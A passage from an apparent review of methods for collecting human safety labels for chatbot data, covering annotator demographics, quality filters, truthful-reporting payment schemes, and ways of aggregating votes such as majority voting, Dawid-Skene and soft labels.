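In DICES, White men had the highest index, 1.26, and chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Latine women scored 1.20 and Asian women 0.54, and half of the 20 groups scored below 1. These groups were very small, with nine White men, 12 Latine women and nine Asian women, and only the result for White men remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In DIVE, White men scored 1.02 and Latinx women 1.03, so two groups that stood out when judging chatbot conversations did not when judging images. A team shouldn't assume that the groups that mattered in someone else's dataset will matter in its own.

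Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest using the index to decide which trait to diversify first. They rank traits by the highest value among each trait's groups, which in DICES was 1.05 for age, 1.07 for gender, 1.14 for race or ethnicity, and 1.26 for race and gender combined. This ranking favours combinations of traits because crossing two traits creates more groups with fewer people in each, and the highest of many noisy values tends to be high by luck alone. The researchers test individual values by shuffling the annotators' demographic profiles and recalculating. This is a good safeguard, but they should test the maximum the same way before anyone spends money based on the ranking.

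### Sending items to the people most likely to object

Few teams can afford a hundred annotators per item. Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety*, tried to get some of the benefit with five. First, a large, diverse pool judges a small set of items in a pilot. The team uses these judgments to find which demographic group says "unsafe" most often for each type of content, such as racial or medical. Every remaining item then goes to five annotators, at least three of them from the group most sensitive to its type of content.

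They simulated this 1,000 times with the labels from DICES, using 50 conversations as the pilot and 300 as the test. A conversation counted as truly unsafe if at least 10% of the full pool had labeled it unsafe, and the five annotators caught it if any of them flagged it. The method caught 83.0% of the unsafe conversations, compared with 79.5% for five people drawn at random from the same pool. The share of flagged conversations that were truly unsafe barely changed, from 96.5% to 96.3%. The method did better than random assignment in about 85% of the simulations.

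That precision is less impressive than it looks, because the 10% rule labelled 92% of the conversations unsafe, so flagging every conversation would have given 92% precision and missed nothing. Parrish and colleagues also tried a 15% rule, which labelled 80% of the conversations unsafe, and found a similar gain, from 83.9% to 87.1%.

The saving in labels is harder to defend at this scale. The method needed 7,500 labels, compared with 42,000 for having everyone judge everything, but 6,000 of the 7,500 were used in the pilot. Spreading the 7,500 labels evenly would have given each of the 350 conversations about 21. Even if only 10% of the pool objected to a conversation, at least one of 21 random annotators would flag it 89% of the time. Random assignment would therefore have caught more unsafe conversations for the same money, though with more false alarms. The method makes much more sense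 for a large dataset, because with 10,000 conversations the same pilot would add less than one label per conversation.

The method also depends on what the pilot contains. In a typical simulation, about 8% of the test conversations had none of the types of content covered in the pilot, so the researchers had to assign annotators to them at random. Because the method is meant to find objections, it assigns each type of content to the people most likely to be upset by it. Parrish and colleagues note that fewer labels mean less exposure overall, but the remaining exposure falls more heavily on particular groups.

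### How much identity predicts

Aroyo and colleagues use demographic traits as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure. They don't claim that age or ethnicity directly causes anyone's ratings. Recent studies give a good deal of support to the objection that these proxies may be too weak to justify the cost.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much demographic traits explain disagreement about each item. No single trait accounted for more than 6.2% of it in any of three datasets, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, with overall agreement between 63% and 71%. Using a different method, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations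 in the Context of Demographic Bias*, attributed only about 8% of the variation in labels of sexist tweets to gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together, and found that the tweet's content mattered far more.

However, small percentages like these can conceal differences that would reverse a verdict. Suppose 59% of one group and 41% of another group of equal size call a reply unsafe, so that a majority vote would label it unsafe in the first group and safe in the second. Two members of the same group will agree 51.6% of the time (0.59² + 0.41²), and two people from different groups 48.4% of the time (2 × 0.59 × 0.41). The 18-point gap between the groups changes agreement by only about three points, and group membership explains about 3% of the variation in labels.

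Averaging makes such a gap visible because individual quirks largely cancel out while the difference between groups remains. With three people from each group, the standard error of the gap is about 40 points, too large to detect an 18-point difference reliably. With 100 from each, it is 7 points. The study of the three datasets found the same pattern in predictions. Giving language models annotators' backgrounds hardly improved their predictions of individual labels but noticeably improved their estimates of how the whole pool would vote.

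Demographic information also seems to help more on some items than on others. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, trained hate speech classifiers with and without annotators' demographic traits on many splits of the same data. The traits helped most when annotators had largely agreed on the training comments and disagreed on the test comments. In one favourable case, they raised the classifier's score by 1.28 points on a 100-point scale, a small gain, and in two less favourable cases they made practically no difference. Shuffling the traits among annotators removed the gain, which is good evidence that it came from real differences between groups.

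Some of the evidence for larger effects is weak. *Beyond Demographics* notes that several earlier studies reported better predictions from demographic traits without checking whether simply knowing which annotator gave the label would have worked as well. <br>

A detailed profile can nearly identify one annotator in a small pool, so the models in the studies that *Beyond Demographics* (2025) lists may have learned individual annotators' habits.

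*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that political ideology was associated with whether people labelled election posts as speculation, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. The test used about 3,000 labels from only 34 people, so a few unusual conservatives or liberals could have produced much of that association. In a different kind of task, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that 550 people's choices about how to act in everyday scenarios were consistent across demographic groups.

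Cai and Zafarani mention the *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that a pattern in a group describes its individual members. This is a strong reason not to treat one Black woman's label as the view of Black women, but a much weaker reason not to recruit enough Black women to see how their views are distributed. If experience is what matters, a dataset maker could also ask annotators about it directly, for example whether they have been targets of online abuse. Their answers would probably be more informative than their age, but the question is also more intrusive.

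### Recruiting by culture or by values

Safety datasets record annotators' cultures much less often than their age or gender. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic information, none of which had balanced its pool on both. They assigned each annotator to a cultural zone based on the World Values Survey. The survey places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. The zones don't always follow geography. The Philippines, for example, belongs to the "Latin America" zone.

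Adding cultural zones to a multilevel model reduced the unexplained differences between annotators by 5.08% on average. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced them by 5.25%. Culture therefore seems to predict about as much as the usual traits, and in six of the datasets it improved predictions when the model already included those traits. The researchers estimate that about 10% of items are unsafe to people in at least one quarter of the cultural map but would pass as safe without enough annotators from there. Recruiting from all four quarters would be far cheaper than recruiting from every country, though it would still treat everyone in a country as culturally alike.

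A team can also use local annotators to learn about local standards. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, annotators judge whether a reply enables harm, illegal acts or physical danger in the legal and social context of a particular place. One of the two Korean pools had nine native speakers. Nine people may be enough to report what Korean law and custom forbid, but they can't show how widely Koreans disagree about those standards.

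Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, grouped annotators by their apparent values instead. A language model read some of each person's labels and wrote a short description of the values behind them, and a second model used the description to predict the person's other labels. The descriptions were more predictive than demographic traits in four of the five datasets that allowed a comparison. The exception was a political survey, where party and ideology were very informative.

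On the larger part of DICES, sorting annotators into two groups kept 60% of the useful information in their earlier labels. One group had a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other was sensitive to potential harm. With four groups, each had nearly the same demographic make-up. This is probably the best evidence that the main divisions in DICES aren't demographic. But the group descriptions come from the labels, so they may reflect little more than how strict each annotator is. An annotator who carelessly clicked "safe" every time would also appear to have a high tolerance for offensive language.

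Recruiting by values would therefore require trial items and a way to exclude careless people before sorting the rest. The team would also have to decide how many people of each kind to include. A census gives the population shares of age groups and ethnicities, but no census measures tolerance for offensive language, and a team that fills half its pool with strict annotators has largely decided how many items will be labeled unsafe. Sorensen and colleagues still recommend collecting demographic information to check for unfairness between groups. Without it, nobody could tell whether the people whose objections were outvoted came mostly from one community.

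## Quality checks that do not punish honest dissent

Dataset makers who have paid for a varied pool of annotators still have to remove people who clicked without reading. This is difficult because careless annotators and sincere dissenters can both give labels that differ from everyone else's. A filter strict enough to catch all the careless annotators will often remove some dissenters too, so the finished dataset shows more agreement than the pool had. The loss is greatest under descriptive labelling, where dissenting labels may be what the dataset maker paid for.

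### Five common checks

| Check | Carelessness it catches | Sincere annotators it may remove |
|---|---|---|
| Items with known answers | Random clicking, ignoring the instructions | People who disagree with whoever set the answers |
| Attention checks, such as "choose 'unsure' here" | Not reading the question | Few, mainly people less fluent in the language |
| Time limits | Answering faster than anyone could read | Fast readers and people with a simple, firm rule |
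| Agreement with the majority | Random clicking | Members of any group that is usually outvoted |
| Expert audit | Repeated misreadings of the policy | People whose views differ from the experts' |

Known-answer items work well when every careful person would give the same answer. If annotators must get at least eight out of ten such items right, someone choosing at random between "safe" and "unsafe" passes about 5% of the time, while a careful annotator who slips on one item in 20 passes about 99% of the time. The ten should include both clearly harmful and clearly harmless items, or someone who always clicks "safe" could pass.

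The expert labels in DICES would make poor known answers for quality checks, because an annotator who always sided with the crowd's majority would have matched them on only 66% of conversations. *A Case for Moving Beyond "Gold Data" in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the correlation between crowd and expert labels ranged from about 0.96 for violent or gory conversations to 0.25 for personal insults. These figures are imprecise because there were few conversations on each topic. Still, known-answer items about gore would mainly test whether annotators are paying attention, while those about insults would mostly measure agreement with the experts' judgment.

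Accuracy checks can also select annotators by their politics. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) reports that political leaning and sexist attitudes affected how accurately 109 annotators labelled sexist and misogynistic content. A team might reasonably exclude people with sexist attitudes from labelling misogyny, but it should record this as a decision about whose views count.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends known-answer items that look like ordinary items and have highly certain answers. In the paper's experiments with preference data, these items revealed annotators' behaviour better than instructed attention checks did. This is probably because even someone who skims everything else can easily spot an instruction to choose a particular button.

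Checking agreement with the majority is riskier, especially when harm is rare. Suppose the majority calls 90 of 100 items safe. Someone who clicks "safe" every time agrees on 90 items. A careful but stricter annotator who flags the 10 items the majority calls unsafe and 15 others agrees on 85. A pass mark of 88% would keep the first person and remove the second.

Expert audits have a similar weakness, and they become expensive when opinions differ. About ten audited items are enough to distinguish most careful annotators from people who click at random if the careful annotators match the expert 95% of the time, but it takes about 60 if they match only 70% of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes expert checking as the industry's usual method of quality control and likewise says that it can require too many samples for preference data.

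### The 19 annotators DICES removed

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 annotators based on haste and uniform answers, two signs of carelessness that don't depend on agreement with other annotators. To spot haste, they calculated how often each annotator spent less than a half, a third and a quarter of the median time on a conversation. They made the final selection by hand.

Identical labels are strong evidence of carelessness in a batch this long and varied. Someone who sincerely found 5% of the conversations unsafe would have almost no chance of labeling all 350 safe. In a batch of 50, the same person would label every conversation safe about 8% of the time. The check would be useless on ordinary tweets. About 0.29% of them are hateful, so a perfect annotator would find nothing hateful in 86% of batches of 50.

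Even these checks changed the make-up of the pool. They removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine annotators. A gender gap this large would be fairly unlikely by chance, though it is less surprising given how many traits one could compare. Perhaps more men rushed. The dataset includes the removed annotators' ratings, so other researchers can test how much removing them matters.

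### Why a majority bonus produces false agreement

Some teams might prefer to pay for good work rather than remove bad work, and the simplest scheme is a bonus for matching the majority. For example, an annotator offered a ten-cent bonus might find a reply unsafe but think there is an 80% chance that the majority will call it safe.

| Annotator's label | Majority says "safe" (80%) | Majority says "unsafe" (20%) | Expected bonus |
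|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" (honest) | 0 cents | 10 cents | 2 cents |
| "Safe" (misreport) | 10 cents | 0 cents | 8 cents |

This person loses six cents per item by answering honestly. If every dissenter makes the same calculation, all annotators will label a reply "safe" even when 30% of the pool finds it unsafe. The agreement coefficient will rise, so the dataset will look better even though it has lost the information about dissent. Threatening to drop people who disagree too often creates the same incentive, except that they risk losing future wages instead of the bonus.

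Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, calls such schemes disguised guessing games. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better by typing "lynx", because few other players will know the species. Likewise, an annotator who recognises an obscure racist code word does better by ignoring it.

### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed *peer prediction*, a way to pay people by comparing their answers without rewarding simple agreement. An annotator only has to give a label. The team uses that label to calculate how likely another annotator, the reference, is to give each possible label to the same item. The first annotator's score depends on the probability calculated for the label the reference actually gave. In the logarithmic version, the score is the natural logarithm of that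 probability.

Their worked example is about product reviews, but the numbers also suit safety labels. Suppose half of all items are mild, and 85% of people call each of these safe. The other half are contested, and 45% of people call each of those safe. Overall, 65% of labels are "safe". An annotator who finds an item unsafe has some evidence that it is contested, so the probability that the reference will say "safe" is

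(0.5 × 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.35 ≈ 0.54

For an annotator who finds the item safe, the same calculation gives 0.71. The scores for someone who privately finds the item unsafe are therefore:

| Annotator's label | Reference says "safe" (54%) | Reference says "unsafe" (46%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" (honest) | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 | −0.69 |
| "Safe" (misreport) | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 | −0.75 |

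A bonus for agreement would favour "safe", because the reference annotator is more likely to choose it. Peer prediction favours the honest label because that label makes the team calculate with the annotator's own probabilities, and a logarithmic score is highest on average when the probabilities are correct. Honesty is therefore the best response if the reference annotator is also honest. This makes truth-telling a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

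The team can turn scores into payments by adding a constant to each score and multiplying the result by a fixed rate, without changing which label pays best. With 1.24 added and each point worth ten cents, an annotator earns about 5.5 cents for an honest label and about 4.9 for misreporting. The difference of about 0.6 cents seems a weak incentive for someone who has to trust mathematics they will probably never check.

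Another equilibrium is for everyone to always answer "safe", which gives each person a score of −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the reference at random after the labels are in, which makes collusion harder, but annotators can discover that "safe" scores well without colluding.

A divided pool causes a different problem, because the calculation assumes that annotators share the team's expectations about how others will respond. Suppose an annotator belongs to a group that notices insults most people miss, and expects the reference answer to be "safe" 90% of the time. The honest label "unsafe" now has an expected score of −0.63, compared with −0.43 for "safe". In this example, misreporting has the higher expected score whenever a dissenter expects more than about 63% of others to say "safe". The scheme therefore fails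 for the people that a diverse pool was meant to include.

Miller and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested modelling different types of rater, or asking people about their expectations as well as their labels. Modelling types of rater requires a history of how each group labels each kind of item, which a new safety dataset doesn't have.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, also published in 2004, asks for those expectations directly. Each annotator gives a label and predicts what share of the pool will choose each label. The score has two parts:

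score = ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *k* is the annotator's own label, *x*ₖ is the share of people who chose it, and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first part is positive when the label is more common than people predicted. The second part, a sum over all the labels, rewards accurate predictions. In it, *p*ⱼ is the annotator's predicted share for label *j*, and the positive number α sets how much accuracy counts.

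Suppose 30 of 100 annotators call a reply unsafe and predict that 30% of annotators will do so, while the other 70 call it safe and predict that 17% will call it unsafe. The geometric means of the predictions are about 20% for "unsafe" and 79% for "safe". An "unsafe" label earns ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.40, and a "safe" label earns ln(0.70/0.79), or about −0.12. With α at 1, the prediction-accuracy part of the score is 0 for the first group and −0.05 for the second. The minority therefore scores higher, with about 0.40 per annotator compared with −0.17 for the majority.

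Truth-telling is an equilibrium here because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. If everyone starts with the same expectations, someone who finds the reply unsafe should expect that view to be somewhat more common than people who disagree would predict. Each person therefore expects their honest label to be the surprisingly common one.

This argument holds only for a large pool of annotators. With three annotators, the share choosing a label can only be 0, a third, two-thirds or 1, so one person's choice can change the score a lot. Lehmann describes later versions that work with two or three people, though they are usually more complex.

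The argument also fails if people start with different expectations. An annotator from a small community may consider an item unsafe but expect only 10% of the pool to say so, when the average prediction is 20%. They can then expect the first part of their score to be about ln(0.10/0.20), or −0.69, if they honestly answer "unsafe", and ln(0.90/0.80), or 0.12, if they answer "safe". If everyone correctly predicts a 30–70 split, both labels earn 0, so an honest answer scores no higher than a dishonest one.

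### Little evidence, and none from paid safety labelling

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes of this kind and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, people paid by peer prediction soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while a group on flat pay was more honest. The experiment favoured flat pay because the game was unusually easy to manipulate and honesty took no effort. Real labelling takes effort, so flat pay might do worse there.

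In most tests of the truth serum, researchers told people that honesty would maximise their reward but didn't explain the scoring. This often made answers more accurate. In one study of how well ordinary people judge content quality, it worked better than a conventional scoring rule. In another, people accepted pre-selected survey answers slightly less often, which suggests less satisficing. But these results mostly show the effect of the promise, which may be false for someone who expects to be outvoted, so a dataset maker who relied on it could be deceiving dissenters.

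No published study appears to have used either scheme to pay people for hate, toxicity or safety labels. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page lists projects on art, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to score answers from language models.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test, using a form of peer prediction to detect annotators who copy their answers from a language model. Annotators gain a point when their label matches another person's on the same item and lose one when it matches that person's label on a different item. Always answering "safe" therefore earns nothing on average. The researchers made these comparisons only between items that a language model had labelled the same way, so copying the model's answers should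 earn close to nothing as well.

On two datasets of subjective labels, this method detected simulated cheats more robustly than the alternatives. The test covered only detection, so it doesn't show how real annotators would respond if their pay depended on the score. The method also assumes that annotators are alike. Suppose 70% of a pool calls one half of the items unsafe and the other half safe, while the remaining 30% does the reverse. Members of the majority would have an average score of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and equally careful members of the minority would average 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

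### Checks that leave room for dissent

It is safer to treat disagreement as a reason to look more closely at an annotator, and to require other evidence before removing anyone. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated videos, did this with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. It flagged people whose scores differed from others' by more than 1.8 points on average, but removed them only if they had also behaved oddly, such as by submitting ratings without ever playing a video, or had often copied and pasted scores. The full set of checks still removed 107 of 459 annotators.

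*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes checking whether annotators give the same label when they see an item again. With 20 repeated items and a pass mark of 15 matching labels, someone who picks "safe" or "unsafe" with equal chance passes about 2% of the time, while a careful person who repeats 90% of their labels passes about 99% of the time, however unpopular their views. The repeated items should include plenty that the annotator first marked unsafe, because otherwise someone who clicks "safe" at random 94% of the time would look consistent. Anyone who gives every item the same label would still pass, so the check for identical labels is also needed.

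*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that paying for effort may also disadvantage contributors who have little time, few resources or little familiarity with the task. A team can look for this by comparing removal rates and bonuses across groups, and by reading a sample of the labels before deleting anyone's work. Recruiting replacements from the same group restores the demographic balance, but if the filter removed people for their opinions, the replacements who pass it will probably not share those opinions.

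## Turning several votes into a training signal

After the quality checks, a dataset maker still has several labels for each item, but most classifiers need a single training target. Suppose 40% of a large annotator pool would call a chatbot's reply unsafe and the other 60% would call it safe. Three annotators drawn at random will disagree 72% of the time, so what a model learns from such replies depends heavily on how the votes are combined.

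### Majority vote and the single objection

A majority vote makes the reply "unsafe" if at least two of the three annotators object. The probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35%. Under an any-vote rule, one objection is enough, and the probability is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The same calculation for other replies gives:

| Share of the pool that objects | "Unsafe" by majority of three | "Unsafe" if any of three objects | The three disagree |
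|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 14% | 14% |
| 20% | 10% | 49% | 48% |
| 40% | 35% | 78% | 72% |
| 60% | 65% | 94% | 72% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% | 48% |

Majority voting exaggerates the more common view, and the effect grows with panel size. With 101 votes, the reply that 40% of people object to would get an "unsafe" majority only about 2% of the time. The any-vote rule, which labels a reply "unsafe" if anyone says so, becomes stricter as the panel grows. A reply that 5% of people object to has a 14% chance of the "unsafe" label with three annotators and a 40% chance with ten, so readers can't interpret the label unless the dataset maker reports how many people were asked.

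The any-vote rule also turns any single annotator's false alarm into an "unsafe" label. Suppose again that 2% of items are harmful, and that each of three annotators catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The any-vote rule then catches almost every harmful item, but about 87% of its "unsafe" labels are false alarms. A majority vote still catches 97% of the harmful items, and only 27% of its "unsafe" labels are false alarms. If the votes differ mainly because of slips, the majority vote is clearly the better rule.

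Majority voting is much harder to defend when annotators sincerely disagree, because it discards the minority's views. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. That depends on who the annotators are, since majority voting would favor another group's view if most of them came from that group.

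*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* examines what majority voting removes from DICES. The researchers inferred one set of rules from the whole pool's majority labels and another from the majority labels within each demographic group. Most groups had their own rules for identifying conversations that they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The researchers suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so that a model also flags what smaller groups find harmful. This is an any-vote rule applied to groups instead of individuals. The added rules can only count as evidence of harm, so a group that considers a flagged conversation harmless cannot clear it.

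Dataset makers can also choose a threshold between these extremes. For *PersonaHate* (2026), a machine-generated hate speech dataset, six language models judged each text, and the researchers tested thresholds of three, four, five and six votes before choosing four. Raising the threshold by one vote can greatly change the results. If the six judges were people drawn from the pool in the example, the reply would be labelled "unsafe" 46% of the time with a threshold of three and 18% with a threshold of four. Testing the options is good practice, but the researchers used an existing dataset after removing all the posts labelled "offensive". Those are the posts most easily confused with hate speech, so the test provides little evidence about which threshold works best on borderline material.

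Counting a reply as unsafe because of a single violation makes more sense when combining answers to different questions than when combining different people's votes. For example, a reply that explains how to make a weapon is still unsafe if it contains no slurs. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) counts a reply as unsafe if it meets any item on a list of harms written for that prompt, unless an exemption applies.

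### Settling disputes or dropping them

Some dataset makers send split votes to an expert, who decides the label. In the example, the final label would be "unsafe" 78% of the time if the expert considers the reply unsafe, and 6% of the time (the chance that all three annotators object) if the expert considers it safe. The label depends mostly on one person's opinion, even though the dataset makers can truthfully report three annotators per item. The expert also never sees the reply in the 28% of cases where the three annotators agree.

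This seems acceptable when the labels are supposed to follow a written policy and the expert knows it best. It also matters less when the policy is clear. The three trained experts in *Beyond Binary Labels* agreed unanimously on 97.88% of replies before anyone settled the rest. For *IndicSafe*, a senior reviewer decided the final human labels, but annotators could label an unclear reply "ambiguous" instead of having to choose "safe" or "unsafe".

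In larger datasets, the adjudicator is often another model. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) built a training set of 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, mostly by translating WildGuardMix. Two language models labelled the English originals with types of harm. When the two models disagreed, the researchers settled the label using WildGuardMix's existing labels and a third, larger model. The third model tended to find harm, so the combined labels contain more violations than those of the first two models.

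A tie-breaker's leaning has a large effect because it applies only to the disputed items. If two random annotators judge the reply in the example and a third breaks ties, the reply is labelled "unsafe" 35% of the time. If the tie-breaker always says "unsafe", this rises to 64%, the same as under the any-vote rule with two annotators. Kumar and colleagues then copied the English labels to the translations, so a single tie-break could decide the label of 17 training examples. Leaning towards harm may be reasonable for a guard model that must miss as little harm as possible. But when three people judged each item in a sample, their alpha was only 0.46, so many of the disputed items probably had no clearly right answer.

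Another option is to drop disputed items. Three annotators would all agree on the reply in the example 28% of the time, and when they did, they would call it safe 77% of the time. A classifier trained on the remaining items has few borderline replies to learn from, and testing a model on those items overstates its performance.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which tests how AI agents behave at risky moments, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Three language models judge each agent's reasoning and action, and the headline results exclude outputs on which they don't reach a majority. To check the judging, the researchers compared a panel of five models with human labels. The panel's most common answer matched the human label 76.5% of the time overall, and 97.7% of the time when all five models agreed. A benchmark that kept only unanimous items could therefore report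 nearly perfect labels without better judges.

The exclusions probably have little effect on the test's main result, the rate of unsafe actions. In the check, the five models gave no single most common answer on 17 of 243 items. Sixteen of those concerned how clearly the agent had recognised the risk, which the models rated on a four-level scale, and none concerned whether its action was safe.

### Dawid–Skene weighting

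A majority vote gives the best annotator and the worst one equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight annotators by their accuracy without knowing the correct labels. It assumes that every item is truly safe or truly unsafe, and that annotators make their errors independently. The unknowns are:

- π, the share of items that are truly unsafe
- *a*ⱼ, the probability that annotator *j* says "unsafe" when the item is unsafe
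- *b*ⱼ, the probability that annotator *j* says "unsafe" when the item is safe

The method estimates them by going back and forth between items and annotators.

1. Start with a guess at *T*ᵢ, the probability that item *i* is unsafe. The item's share of "unsafe" votes will do.
2. Use these guesses to estimate the other quantities. π is the average of *T*ᵢ. With *x*ᵢⱼ equal to 1 if annotator *j* called item *i* unsafe and 0 otherwise, *a*ⱼ = Σᵢ *T*ᵢ*x*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *T*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ = Σᵢ (1 − *T*ᵢ)*x*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ (1 − *T*ᵢ), summed over the items that annotator *j* judged.
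3. Recalculate each item's probability as *T*ᵢ = *U*ᵢ / (*U*ᵢ + *S*ᵢ). *U*ᵢ is π times the probability of the item's votes if it is unsafe, and *S*ᵢ is 1 − π times their probability if it is safe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This procedure is an example of the *expectation–maximisation* algorithm. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before.

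Suppose 30% of items are unsafe. The first annotator catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of safe items, while the other two each catch 50% and wrongly flag 10%. If the first says "unsafe" and the other two say "safe", then *U* is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0675 and *S* is 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0284. The probability that the item is unsafe is *U* / (*U* + *S*) = 0.70, although a majority vote would label it safe.

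This is useful when annotators of uneven skill apply a written policy, but it is a poor fit when they give their own views, because the model cannot represent sincere disagreement. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) classes it with other methods that look for one correct label and treat the rest as error. If 100 annotators are each right 80% of the time, and safe and unsafe items are equally common, a vote of 60 to 40 for "safe" gives a probability of less than one in a trillion that the item is unsafe, even though 40 people objected to it.

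A minority with a consistent view can also lose influence as the calculation proceeds. Suppose the whole pool judges every item, and 40% of annotators object whenever a chatbot's reply changes the subject. The first guess for these replies is 0.4, so step 2 counts the objections mostly as false alarms. Step 3 then usually gives the objectors less weight, and the next round counts an even larger share of their objections as false alarms.

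### Training on the share of votes

With a soft label, the target is 0.33 if one of three annotators objects. The usual way to train on such targets is to minimise the *cross-entropy*

L = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

where *q* is the share of annotators who said "unsafe" and *p* is the model's output. The loss is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For a share of 0.4, it is 0.67 if the model outputs 0.4 and 1.85 if the model is 99% sure the reply is safe.

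If 40% of annotators would vote yes on a reply, the share of yes votes among three annotators will be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, with probabilities of 22%, 43%, 29% and 6%. Each of these targets is wrong, but they average 0.4, so a model that sees many similar replies can learn the right share. Majority labels would teach the same model to output about 0.35, and any-vote labels about 0.78.

Soft labels also work with more than two options. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses a dataset in which three people labelled each post "hateful", "offensive" or "normal". If two choose "hateful" and one chooses "offensive", the target is 0.67 for hateful, 0.33 for offensive and 0 for normal, whereas a majority vote would discard the "offensive" label.

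For a model that sees only the text, training on the share of votes as a soft label has the same effect as training on each vote separately, because the loss for the share is the average of the losses for the votes. Cai and Zafarani trained their hate speech classifier on both kinds of target, but in the first stage, which used only the text, both should have moved its predictions towards the same share. Who had voted mattered only in the second stage, when they added annotators' demographic traits and could give extra weight to comments whose label was uncertain from the text alone.

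Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, trained a Polish guard model on soft labels. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, with seven or eight ratings per text on average. For each text, the model learned to predict the percentage of raters who had chosen each of five harm categories. The researchers did not want to fix a majority rule before anyone knew how the model would be used.

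Scoring the model still required yes-or-no answers. A text counted as hateful if at least 60% of annotators said it was, while the model's output counted as hateful if it was above 0.5. Because these cut-offs differ, if 55% of annotators call a text hateful and the model correctly outputs 0.55, the prediction is counted as a false alarm. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be accurate predictions of a divided vote.

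The digit experiments by Pavlovic and colleagues give a cleaner estimate of what soft labels add. Studies often compare soft labels with a dataset's original labels, so part of any gain may come from asking more people. When new annotators judged the digits, their most common answer differed from the original label on about 3% of ordinary images and 33% of deliberately ambiguous ones. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore also trained models on the new majority labels. On images that divided annotators, soft labels weighted for uncertainty beat these majority labels by 0.9 to 3.9 percentage points across three small networks and two datasets, when scored against the original labels. The researchers consider the larger benefit to be calibration, meaning that the models' probabilities came closer to the spread of human answers. It is uncertain whether gains of this size carry over to hate speech,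 where annotators' values can divide them in a way that they don't for blurry digits.

Many datasets collect graded information and then discard it. Ferrao and colleagues let annotators choose "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful", but the classifiers were trained only on "safe" or "harmful", so an uncertain annotator's vote counted as much as a certain one's.

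Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, keep somewhat more of the information in the votes. They needed labels for very large numbers of machine-written items about Southeast Asian cultures, so they had a language model judge each one ten times, on a scale from 0 ("safe") to 1 ("harmful") in steps of 0.25. They labelled an item "safe" if its average score was below 0.33, "harmful" if it was above 0.66 and "sensitive" in between. If ten random people from the pool in the example each judged the reply either "safe" or "harmful", the same cutoffs would label it "sensitive" 56% of the time, "safe" 38% and "harmful" 5%.

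A middle label describes that reply better than either extreme, but ten votes for "sensitive" give the same 0.5 average as five for "safe" and five for "harmful". The ten votes also come from one model, so their spread measures only how consistent that model is. Native speakers checked samples and found the safety label correct on about 92% of them.

### Predicting each annotator

A soft label records how many people objected but not which ones. Keeping that information requires a model that predicts each annotator's label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested three designs on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The first design trained a separate model for each annotator. The second trained one model with 18 outputs. The third also shared one model of the text, but gave each annotator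 a separate final layer. For each design, the researchers took the majority vote of the 18 predictions and compared it with the majority vote of the people who had labelled the post.

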